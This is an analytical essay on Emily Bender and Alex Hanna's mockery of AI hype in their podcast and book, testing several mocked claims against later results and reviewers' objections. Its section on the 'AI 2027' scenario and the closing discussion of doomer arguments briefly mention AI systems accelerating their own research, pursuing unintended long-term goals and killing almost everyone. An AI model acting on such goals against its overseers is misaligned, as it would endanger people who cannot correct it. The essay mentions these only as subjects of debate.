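# "Ridicule as praxis": Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's mockery of AI hype

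## The podcast, the book and the authors' reasons for ridicule

The linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna mock inflated claims about artificial intelligence as a deliberate form of criticism and political action, which they call "ridicule as praxis." They do this on *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, a podcast that grew out of a live video stream in August 2022, and in *The AI Con*, a book for general readers published in May 2025. They believe that companies, investors and much of the press exaggerate what the technology can do, that the exaggeration makes money for the people behind it, and that laughing at it is a reasonable response.

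Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington who works mainly on computational linguistics. With three co-authors she wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), a paper about large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce more text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, Horgan summarizes the paper as arguing that these models understand language no better than parrots do and that they worsen climate change and inequality.

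Hanna is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a nonprofit that studies the harms of AI and tries to imagine better uses of technology. Timnit Gebru, one of Bender's co-authors on the parrots paper, founded the institute. Hanna was previously a senior research scientist on Google's Ethical AI team. She studies the data behind AI systems and the workers who produce it.

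In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna define hype as talking up a person, product or technique until consumers feel that they "absolutely need to buy or invest in" it right away, for fear of missing out. AI hype, then, means claims that overstate what AI systems do or will do, usually to the benefit of the people making the claims. People often disagree about whether a claim is overstated, so anyone who calls it hype is taking a side.

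Praxis is a Greek word for action. Marxist thinkers, and later the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, used it for action that follows from a theory and aims to change society. An appeal to ridicule is the fallacy of treating a claim as false because someone has made it look absurd, without giving a reason against it. The classic example is asking a believer in evolution whether the ape was on their grandmother's side. Joking about a claim isn't fallacious if you also give a reason against it, and Bender and Hanna defend themselves this way. In the preface to their book, they compare their criticisms to needles, which get their strength from linguistic and sociological analysis and their sharpness from humor.

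### How the show began

Bender and Hanna met on Twitter in 2020. Hanna was in a group writing papers on how AI researchers test their systems and handle data, and the group invited Bender to join. One paper compared the field's "general" benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book, where a door marked "everything else" leads outside. After the papers were done, the group chat continued, largely as a place to scoff at AI news.

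The hosts write in their newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 (2024), that in April 2022 the chat turned to bad academic talks on YouTube. Both women were used to rebutting hype in writing, which didn't suit video. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher in the chat, suggested copying *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, an American television comedy in which mad scientists force a man to watch terrible old films, and he and his robot companions joke over the soundtrack to get through them. Hanna was a fan of the show, but Bender had never seen it and typed its name wrong.

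Their first target was "Can Machines Learn How to Behave?", an essay that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, posted that August. It drew on his conversations with a Google chatbot, and Medium estimated its reading time at an hour. Bender had written a rebuttal of an earlier post of his, but this one was too long to answer point by point, so she asked the chat who wanted to give it the television treatment. DAIR dates the resulting stream to 31 August 2022. Technical problems took up a third of the hour, and the hosts needed two more streams to finish the essay. The fourth stream, on "AI art", was the first with guests. In spring 2023, with DAIR paying for a producer, they began releasing the recordings as a podcast.

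### What happens in an episode

In each episode, the hosts take apart a "hype artifact", their term for a paper, essay, advertisement or video that they consider full of hype. They put it on screen, read it aloud and interrupt the reading with comments, often joined by a guest who knows the subject. Viewers type jokes into a live chat, and the hosts read out the good ones.

*About That 'Dangerous Capabilities' Fanfiction* (Bender and Hanna, 2024) is an example of the routine, though Hanna missed that recording. Bender and her guest, the computer scientist Ali Alkhatib, discussed a Google DeepMind paper on testing models for dangerous abilities. Alkhatib read the abstract in a hammy voice and asked whether he had overdone it, and Bender told him it was perfect. She then objected that the paper's summary table graded the model with filled-in circles before the tests were explained or any numbers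 given, a criticism readers can check. Alkhatib joked that the first supposed threat to humanity on the list was persuading someone to give $20 to charity. But the charity was a harmless stand-in, since the test measured whether a chatbot could talk a person out of money. Taken alone, that joke is an appeal to ridicule, so good and bad uses of the method can occur within minutes of each other.

The show's rule is to "always read the footnotes", because checking the sources behind a grand claim often exposes thin methods or careless citation. Hanna gave Hendrix (2023) an example in *Your Guides Through the Hellscape of AI Hype*. A well-known Microsoft paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in a language model had cited a 1994 statement, signed by 52 people, that backed the claims of *The Bell Curve* about race and intelligence. The lead author contacted them about the footnote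 and removed the reference. Bender declined to credit the show for the change, since she had also complained on Twitter. The removal is one of the few concrete results either of them mentions, and it came more from checking the footnotes than from ridicule.

Most episodes end with "Fresh AI Hell", a quick run through smaller news items. Hanna introduces it with an improvised skit or song on a prompt that Bender gives her without warning. She and Bender showed Hendrix one item, a post in which a technology consultant proposed the equation E = mc² + AI to symbolize AI's growing role in the future. Hanna said there was "nothing to deconstruct".

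The podcast has a respectable audience for a show of its kind. In their third-birthday episode in September, Hanna and Bender (2025) reported 250,000 downloads, about 124,000 of them from that year, which Hanna credited partly to the book. In episode 89, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), recorded on 16 November, the hosts criticized Democratic politicians for courting the tech industry and AI safety groups after an election in which, in their view, voters had rejected both AI boosters and new data centers.

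### *The AI Con* and its names for AI

On the podcast the hosts always have something to respond to, but the book had to make the case on its own. It starts with the term "AI", which Bender and Hanna consider a marketing label for a jumble of unrelated technologies: systems that make decisions about people, classify images, recommend films, transcribe or translate, and generate text and pictures. They argue that lumping these together makes each look cleverer than it is. They would rather people spoke of automation and asked what is being automated. They approve of some tools, such as spell-checkers and the image processing that helps radiologists, which they regard as well tested and having a clear purpose.

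The "con" is selling the rest as something close to a mind. The authors lump together boosters, who promise that AI will solve humanity's problems, and doomers, who warn that it may wipe humanity out, though the two groups usually see themselves as opponents. Both, they say, treat AI as imminent, inevitable and hugely powerful, and differ only on the outcome. So they mock doomers as well as boosters. They object that doomers' warnings draw attention away from harms already happening, such as the arrest of Robert Williams in front of his daughters after Detroit police trusted a false facial recognition match.

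The jokes rest on an argument about language, which Bender set out in May 2025 on Voices of VR, a technology podcast. A language pairs forms (sounds, spellings) with meanings, but the text that a language model learns from contains only the forms. A system can't learn what isn't in its training data, so it can't learn meaning. Readers feel otherwise because people make sense of any text by imagining a mind behind it, even when there is none. If that's right, people who are impressed by a chatbot's fluency are mistaken about where the meaning comes from. But the argument is about understanding, and doesn't by itself establish which tasks such a system can or can't do.

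The authors' substitute names for AI are meant to interrupt that mistake. They ask readers to imagine scare quotes around "AI" every time they see it, or to swap in something ridiculous:

- "Mathy maths" is baby talk for statistics and simply makes the thing sound small.
- SALAMI, short for Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences, does the same with sausage. It's hard to ask solemnly whether salami will take over the world.
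- "A racist pile of linear algebra" is an accusation as well as a joke: these systems repeat the prejudices in their data.
- "Synthetic text extruding machine" (or "text extrusion machine") recasts the chatbot as factory equipment squeezing out language-shaped material. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, a radio interview from autumn 2025, Bender said that she chose "extrude" because "it's a little gross".
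- "Spicy autocomplete" points to the mechanism, which is predicting a likely next word over and over.

"Stochastic parrot" is the famous phrase, and the hardest to classify ("stochastic" means governed by chance). Bender told KQED that she and her co-authors wanted to make vivid how language models work, and that she was surprised when people took the phrase as an insult, since only something that can take offense can be insulted. Her surprise is a little hard to credit, because *The AI Con* lists "stochastic parrots" among its favorite ridiculous phrases. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted in 2022 that he was a stochastic parrot "and so are you". Bender read this partly as an attempt to reduce what it means to be human to something a program could match.

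The names have also become a private language. In the birthday episode, Bender talked about recording short explainers so that newcomers would know what the hosts mean by "mathy maths", and she wanted the catchphrases on the show's imaginary cake. A phrase that needs explaining does little to deflate hype for a newcomer, but regular listeners who hear it know they are among friends.

### Why ridicule

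The authors have never set out their reasons in one place, but across the book and the interviews there are about five.

Bender and Hanna gave their most direct reason for ridicule on a radio show, in This Is Hell!'s *Recognizing AI Hype and How People Can Fight Back* (2025). They described ridicule as praxis as a way of "pointing out that the emperor wears no clothes" and of showing that the technology isn't that impressive: "It is mid", slang for mediocre. In Andersen's tale, the child makes it possible for the crowd to say what it can already see. But "mid" is a judgment on the quality of the output, and such judgments can go out of date. Bender has also made an argument that doesn't depend on current quality. In the birthday episode, she recalled Google's AI search summary recommending glue to keep the cheese on a pizza, and said that parents could use such blunders to teach children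 that "it's all like this". Companies will announce better versions, she argued, but the insides stay the same, and when the answer isn't stupid, that is luck. On this view, no improvement could make the mockery unfair, so none could count as evidence against the view either, which is a weakness in a claim about technology.

Bender and Hanna also ridicule AI hype because of the money it attracts. They write that comparing computers to human brains "inspires awe", which brings in investors who are afraid of missing out. By their figures, AI and machine learning companies took $27.1 billion, nearly half of all venture capital, in the second quarter of 2024. Mockery is meant to prevent that awe. They hope to teach readers to "resist the urge to be impressed", a stated aim that a reviewer for HASTAC's *CBR* (2026) highlights. *The ouroboros of hype* (Walters, 2025) quotes a passage from the book's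 final chapter in which they add that piercing the "cultural bubble" around Altman and his kind helps to upset the idea that AI's spread is inevitable. For the same reason, they won't begin their criticism with a compliment. When told that critics should first admit how impressive the systems are, Hanna answered that plenty of people were already celebrating the technology.

Bender and Hanna also use ridicule for relief. Every episode opens with a promise of catharsis, and in the DeepMind episode Bender used the phrase "ridicule as praxis" to describe how she and her guest were "getting through it". The newsletter describes listeners who had felt alone amid the hype, wondering why nobody else saw through it, and who found one another through the show. Bender told KQED much the same about people whose workplaces had gone "completely gaga" for the technology. Group chats full of jokes kept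 her and Hanna going through the abuse that their criticism attracted.

A fourth reason concerns status. In the birthday episode, a parent asked how much contact a child should have with language models. Hanna thought that banning them would make them attractive and that trolling their use works better, because "kids know what's not cool". Chapter 7 of *The AI Con* gives adults similar advice, in a passage quoted by Mulvihill (2026) in *CBR*. If a friend shares an AI-made picture on Instagram, it says, readers should mock the picture, "troll the hell out of" the friend and tell them that synthetic media is "cheap and tacky". The podcast usually mocks companies or prominent researchers, but this passage extends the mockery to readers' friends.

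The last reason is the lack of consent. At a book event in Seattle, Anna Lauren Hoffmann pointed out that the characters in *Mystery Science Theater 3000* have no choice about the films, and asked why Bender and Hanna put themselves through AI hype voluntarily. Bender replied that everyone is being made to undergo the hype, so there is a "non-consensual element to it". Small examples came up when the two appeared on Because Language's *The A.I. Con*, where a host counted six buttons for an AI assistant around the PDF of their book, and Hanna complained that Google had put its Gemini button where her email's archive button used to be.

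Two of the reasons, relief and consent, don't depend on changing anyone's mind. A show can comfort people who already agree with it, and a captive audience may heckle even if heckling changes nothing. If the other three are sound, people who hear the mockery should come away less impressed by AI, less keen to buy it or invest in it, and more embarrassed to be seen using it. Bender and Hanna expect lasting effects too. Bender has described the public of 2022 as having no immunity to AI hype, and the pair's work as a vaccine. In the book's final chapter, in a passage quoted by Hughey, they forecast that the more people learn to spot and resist hype, "the smaller and less destructive the hype bubble will be". The technology news site 404 Media interviewed them in 2025 and billed the episode, *Ridicule as Praxis*, as explaining "why ridicule works to keep big tech's claims in check", which assumes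 that ridicule does work.

The experiences Bender and Hanna report fit the morale reasons better. Hanna told Hendrix (2025), in *Taking on the AI Con*, that educating policymakers had been "really awful" and educating the public "very fruitful", but the evidence she offered was comments from people who had been waiting for someone to put their existing feelings into arguments. They have had less success with people who like the technology. Bender said on Voices of VR that she had yet to see an enthusiastic user won over by hearing about harm to others, and Hanna agreed that the environmental and labor arguments mostly don't persuade them. Hanna found it more persuasive to tell people that these tools could take away control over their own work or erode their ability to think a problem through, and neither argument uses ridicule.

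Bender and Hanna don't expect ridicule to be enough on its own. Bender told KQED that it was one antidote among several, along with solidarity, labor movements and human connection. In Chapter 7, they also suggest questions for readers to ask anyone selling automation (how did you evaluate it, who benefits, who gets hurt and what can those people do about it?) and call on governments to enforce existing law against AI companies, ban some uses outright and make firms prove that their products do no harm.

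## Five targets of the mockery, and how the claims have fared

Some of the claims that Bender and Hanna laughed at are now old enough to check. The five cases here run from April 2023 to May 2026 and aren't a representative sample. Bender and Hanna had listed 74 episodes by February 2026, many of them about topics such as border surveillance or chatbot therapy, where claims can't be checked against a score. Choosing testable claims favors disputes about what AI can do over disputes about whom it harms, and Bender and Hanna may well do better on the second kind.

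### The "Sparks" paper and its footnote

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research, who had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4, posted a 154-page paper called *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They had tested the model on mathematics, coding, law, medicine and many other subjects. They concluded that one could reasonably see it as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

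Two weeks later, Bender and Hanna (2023) sharply criticized the paper in *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella*. Bender called it a "fan fiction novella" and apologized to writers of fan fiction. The two then spent a while mocking Bubeck's Twitter picture, a cartoon of him in sunglasses that Hanna called "the popped collar of the 2020s". They said they were mocking his self-presentation and not his features, but neither is relevant to GPT-4.

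Bender also made a serious argument about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people use it to measure. She said a bar exam at least tries to test whether a person has the knowledge a lawyer needs. Nobody had shown that a pass means anything similar when a language model takes the exam. Bubeck and his colleagues partly conceded this when they described their own approach as somewhat subjective and informal. But Bender also said she hadn't read the whole paper and wouldn't waste her time on the long stretches of GPT-4 output, which were the paper's evidence.

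Her criticism of the paper's citations held up better. Near the end of the paper, Bender noticed a remark that the field might need a more robust definition of intelligence, so she went back to the introduction to see which one Bubeck's team had used. It cited a 1994 statement by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson and her co-signatories. The first line mentioned *The Bell Curve*, and Bender briefly hoped ("naive little me") that the psychologists were rebutting the book. Instead, the signatories denied that IQ tests are biased against Black Americans and asserted that racial groups cluster at different points on the scale. Anyone can repeat that check, and Bubeck later removed the reference. Bender went on to say that "if you scratch an AI practitioner, you find a racist", but one bad citation can't support that generalization.

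Another footnote proved useful later in the same episode. The open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments began with a claim about AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence", and the first source it cited was the stochastic parrots paper. As a co-author, Bender could say that the paper was not about such systems.

The definition's tainted source doesn't settle what GPT-4 could do, though, and removing the source didn't fix the larger problem, which was that there was no agreed test for AGI. There still isn't one. Hanna and Bender (2025) were criticizing yet another definition in December 2025, and without an agreed test nobody can judge whether the paper's headline claim is right. The looser suggestion in the word "sparks", that GPT-4 was an early stage of something much more general, has held up well. Models in December 2026 often finish software jobs that would take a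 skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. This progress doesn't fix the tests in the 2023 paper, but it is evidence against dismissing the whole paper as fiction.

### *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up AI research. It has two possible endings, and in one of them the machines kill almost everyone. In *AGI*, Bender and Hanna (2025) read long stretches of it aloud under the subtitle "'Imminent', 'Inevitable', and Inane". "Inevitable" is a little unfair, because Bender also read out the authors' warning that events in 2027 might plausibly go up to five times slower or faster.

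Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote that they made concrete predictions so that others could disagree in public and everyone could later see who was right. Hanna heard this as "debate me, bro", and she didn't want to debate premises that she considered "absolutely batshit". Bender agreed: "we're gonna ridicule them, is what we're gonna do." So the hosts made almost no forecasts of their own, which leaves mainly the predictions by Kokotajlo's group to grade.

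The forecasts in AI 2027 have a mixed record. AI 2027 predicted that by mid-2025 coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software that a model has to fix. Anthropic reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, and OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5 two days later, so the forecast was about ten points too high. Even Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, scored only 80.9%. The 85% figure was among the easiest claims in the document to check, but Bender read it out without mocking it or arguing against it, then moved on to ask what "half an hour" of internet research by an AI was supposed to mean.

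*AI 2027* imagined that the largest data centers ever would be built in late 2025, and that a model would be trained with 3 × 10²⁷ calculations, 150 times the paper's estimate for GPT-4. Hanna asked where such numbers came from, given that Microsoft and others were "already scaling back" construction. It was reasonable to ask for a source, but investment has grown instead. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft made about $410 billion in capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The same four companies' plans for 2026, which Fortune listed that October in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, add up to as much as $740 billion.

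The scenario centers on AI that does AI research. In early 2026, it has OpenBrain making algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI help. Hanna called the idea that this sort of automated science has any bearing on real science "really bonkers". Bender objected that the scenario treats a computer science degree as a course in programming language syntax, without software testing or algorithm design. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

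That estimate needs some care because Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind it, and the company profits from looking advanced. It also measures how much of the work AI leads, while the forecast was about how much faster the work goes, so the 50% figure remains unconfirmed. Still, a rise from under 1% to 26% in half a year is much closer to what Kokotajlo and his co-authors described than to what the hosts thought possible. The wilder parts of the scenario are set in 2027 and later, so nobody can judge them yet.

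The hosts' best moment was about politics. The scenario includes a 10,000-person protest against AI in Washington in 2026, and Hanna, who has studied protest, said that this "absolutely sent" her. She argued that people march about jobs, the economy and other pressing concerns, but rarely against a technology as such. A crowd of 10,000 is also small for Washington, where she put the largest Iraq War protest at 300,000. A viewer searched the document for the word "union" and did not find it.

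Her account fits some of what followed. The news items that Bender and Hanna listed for their 2026 episodes include residents of Festus, Missouri, voting out council members who had approved a data center, and the November election results on data centers. The Festus voters had a particular building to object to. The hosts chose these items, so they illustrate her account but don't show how common such opposition is.

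Hanna also mistook FutureSearch, a forecasting company, for an AI model. She noticed the name among the credits for the timelines forecast and said she wasn't surprised that the authors had used a model to write "some of this". Bender wondered aloud whether FutureSearch was people, then went back to what she called the "main stupid thing". The show tells its listeners to read the footnotes, but the hosts skipped this one.

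### Ten thousand trials

In the birthday episode of September 2025, a listener asked Hanna and Bender whether success at the ICPC, a programming contest for university students, helped Google and OpenAI's claim to be approaching AGI. Both companies were boasting that their systems had solved most or all of that year's problems. Hanna said she didn't know the contest. She recalled a company's earlier claim to have solved every problem in what she thought was the "Math Olympiad", but said it had given each one "something like 10,000 trials". "You kind of brute forced this," she said, and added that parts of the ICPC were probably in the training data.

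The figure is real but comes from a different contest. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI described entering a version of its o1 model in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition for school students. The model finished near the middle of the field under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. When OpenAI allowed it 10,000 per problem, its score passed the gold-medal mark. "Brute force" fairly describes the second result, and OpenAI published both results together.

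At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, writing proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit. At that year's ICPC finals, OpenAI reported that its system solved all 12 problems within the five hours allowed, 11 of them on the first submission and the last on the ninth. Google DeepMind's system solved ten, and the best student team solved 11.

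Both companies did some searching to produce those submissions. OpenAI had two models generate candidate solutions and one of them choose which to submit, while Google DeepMind used several agents that wrote, ran and revised code. Neither company said how much computing this took, and a critic could fairly ask. But neither submitted 10,000 answers to the judges. The organizers write new problems for each final, so the training data could have contained similar problems but not the solutions to these.

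Bender's own reply to the listener was better: "if you don't define it, you can't measure if you're getting closer to it." The same objection holds against the "Sparks" paper, and it's a good answer to a company that claims progress toward AGI. But it doesn't address the narrower claim that the systems were getting better at hard problems.

Open problems make a cleaner test than contests do, because there is no solution anywhere to copy. Two results from 2026 bear directly on Hanna's objections:

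- The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, and gives a simple condition that was supposed to guarantee that such a map can be undone by another polynomial map. By July a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), noted that it takes very little time to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.
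- In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

By then the hosts had moved to other complaints. In August 2026 Bender and Hanna listed an article whose headline reported experts accusing OpenAI of research misconduct over its mathematics. In September they listed a statement by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, which they described as being about OpenAI "trying to take credit for his work". Credit matters a good deal to mathematicians, and the critics may be right about these disputes. But the listener had asked whether the systems can do the mathematics, which is a separate question.

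### Glue on the pizza, and 18,000 waters

The glue advice appeared in Google's AI search summaries in May 2024. Bender's lesson for children was that all such output is alike and right only "by chance". Later in the birthday episode, Hanna read out a BBC headline about Taco Bell reconsidering its AI drive-through after a man ordered 18,000 waters. The hosts enjoyed the story but didn't draw a lesson from it.

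Bender is right that a language model produces its good and bad answers by the same process, but it doesn't follow that the good answers are luck. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions with four options each. Guessing would get about 25 right, and the chance of guessing 90 is too small for anyone to ever see it happen. A model that scores 90 on questions it hasn't seen has learned something that tracks the answers, whether or not we call it understanding. Models usually pick their words with some randomness, but that doesn't make their right answers luck, just as it isn't luck when a die loaded to land on six 98% of the time does so.

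The glue also had a particular cause. Google's system summarizes pages its search engine finds, and it had picked up an old joke from the forum site Reddit. Google later said it had cut back its use of such posts. That kind of change removes a class of errors without altering the language model, so "it's all the same on the inside" is a poor guide to how often the whole product goes wrong.

Measuring how often AI search gives ridiculous answers requires knowing the total number of searches. A hundred such answers might come from a thousand searches, an error rate of 10%, or from a hundred million, a rate of one in a million, and the screenshots would look identical. People also share errors because they are funny, so a collection of screenshots can't show which errors are typical. No one makes a meme of a wrong tax deadline, though it does more harm than advice to put glue on pizza.

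The companies' numbers weren't much better. Taco Bell told the BBC that its system had successfully handled two million orders, but a failure rate can't be calculated from that either without the number of failures. Google said that fewer than one in seven million searches with AI summaries had violated its content policies, but that figure excludes ordinary wrong answers, which don't violate those policies.

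Failures can still prove some things. A single failure refutes a claim that a system never makes a certain mistake, and where a mistake could kill someone, a handful may be enough reason not to use the system. Failures can also expose missing precautions. The post that Hanna read out described a man ordering one water, then 18,000, then minus one, then a water "well done". It follows an old programmers' joke about a software tester who walks into a bar and orders a beer, zero beers, an enormous number of beers and minus one beer. The criticism behind the joke is that somebody should have tested the silly orders before customers placed them, and that criticism applies whatever the error rate is.

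A weaker version of Bender's lesson also still holds. A chatbot can sound as confident when it's wrong as when it's right, so a reader can't pick out the bad answers by their tone. That would be worth telling a child whether the error rate was 2% or 40%.

### The 20x engineer

In May 2026 Bender and Hanna titled an episode "Beware the 20x Engineer", after the "10x engineer" of programming lore, who is worth ten ordinary ones. The episode summary begins with an imagined opponent, who admits that language models are bad at some things but insists that "you can't deny that they're useful for programming!" The hosts promised to break down "key myths" about productivity. Their targets included a Yale Budget Lab report on how AI adoption might affect the economy, and gstack, a set of AI coding tools from the investor Garry Tan.

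The joke holds up as a criticism of the claimed multiple, and some AI enthusiasts would agree with it. Willison (2025), in *No, AI is not Making Engineers 10x as Productive*, calls himself a "pretty huge proponent" of programming with AI but has never found the 10x claims convincing. He estimated that language models made him two to five times as productive at typing code, which is a small part of his job. If typing takes up a fifth of the working week and becomes five times faster, the same work takes 84% as long, a speed-up of about 1.2 times. To become 20 times as productive overall, an engineer would need AI to take over at least 95% of the job, even if it did its share instantly. AI agents have taken on much more than typing since Willison wrote that, but reviewing, deciding what to build and talking to customers still take time.

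Two studies from later in 2026 provide figures relevant to the joke. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (bundles of changes submitted for review) per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise. That is a large increase, but only a tenth of 20x. It may also somewhat overstate the tools' effect, since people under orders to double a count can split their work into smaller pieces.

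According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

So the hosts had good reason to distrust the big multiples, but much less reason to treat the usefulness of AI for programming as a myth. In the summary of a July 2025 episode, Bender and Hanna called language models as coders a "fad". By September 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code at Anthropic, a leading AI company, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). The May episode's "Fresh AI Hell" segment also included a claim by CircleCI, which sells tools for testing and releasing software, that the AI productivity boom "isn't all hype". The two studies broadly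 support that modest claim.

### Where there was an argument under the joke

The mockery held up best when it pointed to something listeners could check for themselves, such as the Gottfredson citation, the missing definition of AGI, the untested drive-through or a multiple larger than the arithmetic supported. Hanna's scorn for the imaginary protest also held up, because she gave reasons from a subject she knows. The mockery of Bubeck's sunglasses made no argument. The hosts did worst when they laughed at something they could have checked, as with FutureSearch and the 10,000 trials, or when they relied on an assumption about what the systems would never manage.

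## What reviewers and fellow critics say about the mockery

Of about 1,200 Goodreads ratings of *The AI Con*, 63% were four or five stars and 12% were one or two. The unhappy reviewers are more useful for judging the mockery, because they point to passages where they think the jokes did damage. Some of the book's critics share Bender and Hanna's low opinion of the AI industry, so they are hard to dismiss as boosters.

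### Will AI take jobs or not?

In September 2025 a reader on Goodreads complained that Bender and Hanna had taken "ridicule as praxis" so far that a good jab mattered more than consistency. The reader's main example is two consecutive sentences about jobs. In the first, Goldman Sachs is "saying the quiet part aloud", that it has found a way to save "a boatload of money by replacing you". In the second, automated replacement is "a persistent myth". The reader couldn't see how both could be true, and concluded that the book offers "ridicule as comfort" at best, for people who feel in on the joke. The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog made much the same complaint in *"The AI Con" Con*, asking how AI can be replacing writers if it writes useless slop.

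AI can do a job badly and still replace the people who do it, if employers will accept worse work. A company may fire its copywriters because a chatbot is cheap, even though it writes badly. The plan to replace people is then real, but the machine's ability to do their job is a myth. Another Goodreads reader retells a similar example from the book, in which film studios would have AI produce an unwatchable script and then hire writers to "edit" it, which would mean rewriting the whole thing for an editor's pay.

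So the two sentences are consistent only where the substitute really is worse, which varies by job. In programming, where AI now does much of the work, the "myth" half is hard to defend. Layoff figures don't settle the matter either. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026), two critics of the industry, Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental impact, and the philosopher Travis LaCroix, note that US employers cited AI in cutting more than 100,000 jobs in 2026. But an employer can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and the figure doesn't measure how well the work is done now.

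The reader was also right that Bender and Hanna don't explain how to tell which productivity gains are real, though they do show that some supposed automation is hidden labor in poorer countries. The reader caught a factual mistake too: they confuse power looms, which weave cloth, with water frames, which spin yarn.

### Snark and the missing benefits

Jerry Lawson, a lawyer who writes about legal technology, reviewed the book in July 2025 for LLRX, an online journal about legal research. He enjoyed the snark when Bender and Hanna aimed it at boosters who say that AI could destroy humanity while opposing any limits on it, but he wrote that the style borrowed from television "often privileges snark over substance". He thought "mathy maths" sounded like something a frustrated junior high school student would make up, and the name-calling reminded him of "Crooked Hillary".

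Lawson preferred *AI Snake Oil*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which also debunks AI products but acknowledges early on that generative AI is already useful. He found no such acknowledgment in *The AI Con*. As an example, he described a YouTube interview in which the host, Alex Kantrowitz, told Bender and Hanna that ChatGPT had helped him make the most of a short visit to Paris. They advised Kantrowitz, who doesn't speak French, to look at French newspapers and ask people in Paris for tips.

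Bender answers that this kind of objection starts from the wrong question. In her lecture slides, she follows "What is 'generative AI' good for?" with a harder question, "When, if ever, is synthetic text safe, appropriate, and desirable?" A useful tool can fail that test, for instance by harming someone other than its user. The book also gives readers questions that go beyond usefulness, such as who gets hurt.

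Those questions are better than the advice about French newspapers. Kantrowitz could judge ChatGPT's tips by whether he enjoyed his day, and the worst likely outcome was a bad lunch. The harder issue is what OpenAI owes the travel writers whose work it used to train ChatGPT. Someone could answer all the questions honestly and still decide that the chatbot was fine for planning a holiday. Bender and Hanna didn't seem to consider that possibility, at least in that interview.

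They do acknowledge benefits elsewhere, so Lawson goes too far when he accuses them of claiming that AI is "always worthless". In the book, they approve of some tools, such as spell-checkers. In social media posts complaining that the writer Cory Doctorow had misconstrued critics' work, Bender called language modeling a useful component of many technologies that people can build without exploiting anyone. Her example was automatic transcription built by and for the Māori, which includes a model of their language. But she and Hanna withhold credit from general-purpose chatbots, the kind of AI that most of their readers will have tried. Even the physicist Suvrat Raju, who called the book "a valuable intervention", was puzzled by their reluctance to recognize real advances. His review in The India Forum was headlined *Sharp on Industry, Thin on Science* (Raju, 2025).

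The book also has more substance than Lawson's phrase implies. An extract published by Literary Hub, *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, traces today's hype to the Cold War, when AI's founders sought defense money with huge claims, little evidence and changing criteria for success. This is an ordinary historical argument that readers can check against the record.

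Lawson's stronger criticism came from checking a citation. Bender and Hanna promise in their preface to cite their sources and give credit, but Lawson found that on page 97 they quote a Wharton professor's hope that AI will be education's "biggest equity opportunity" without naming him. They reply that "a long history of ed tech" shows otherwise. The professor is Ethan Mollick, whose bestseller *Co-Intelligence* describes using AI in his own classes. Lawson had taught in a crowded school in one of the poorest counties in West Virginia, and he thought AI would have helped his students a great deal. His hunch is no better as evidence than theirs, but Mollick had tried teaching with AI. Bender and Hanna, whose show tells people to read the footnotes, should have told readers where to find his account.

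Another Goodreads reader went much further than Lawson and said names like "text extrusion machine" were hate speech against AI. Bender's view that only something able to take offense can be insulted is a good reply to that. The reader also argued that people who get used to abusing lifelike machines may go on to abuse people, but offered no evidence.

### Does the book answer the doomers?

Bentham's Bulldog's main criticism is that Bender and Hanna "never discuss the arguments on the other side". He also ridicules them, accusing them of "stochastically parroting" their thesis for years. He quotes the book at length, so readers can check his criticism against what it says about the risk that AI will cause a catastrophe.

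In the passages he quotes, Bender and Hanna describe the feared scenario as one in which machines become "sentient" enough to have preferences unlike humanity's. He objects that hardly anyone who worries about this thinks sentience is required. A chess program plays to win without having any feelings about winning. These people worry that a capable system will pursue a long-term goal its makers didn't intend.

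The book then rejects research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want) because, the authors write, it presupposes that AI development is inevitable. That doesn't follow, since people buy fire insurance without thinking that a fire is inevitable. They add several further reasons:

- What companies sell as AI doesn't work or help for most people on earth. This may be a good reason not to build it, but it has little bearing on whether a more capable version would be dangerous.
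- Mass automation isn't socially desirable. Many doomers would agree, and would give this as a reason to worry.
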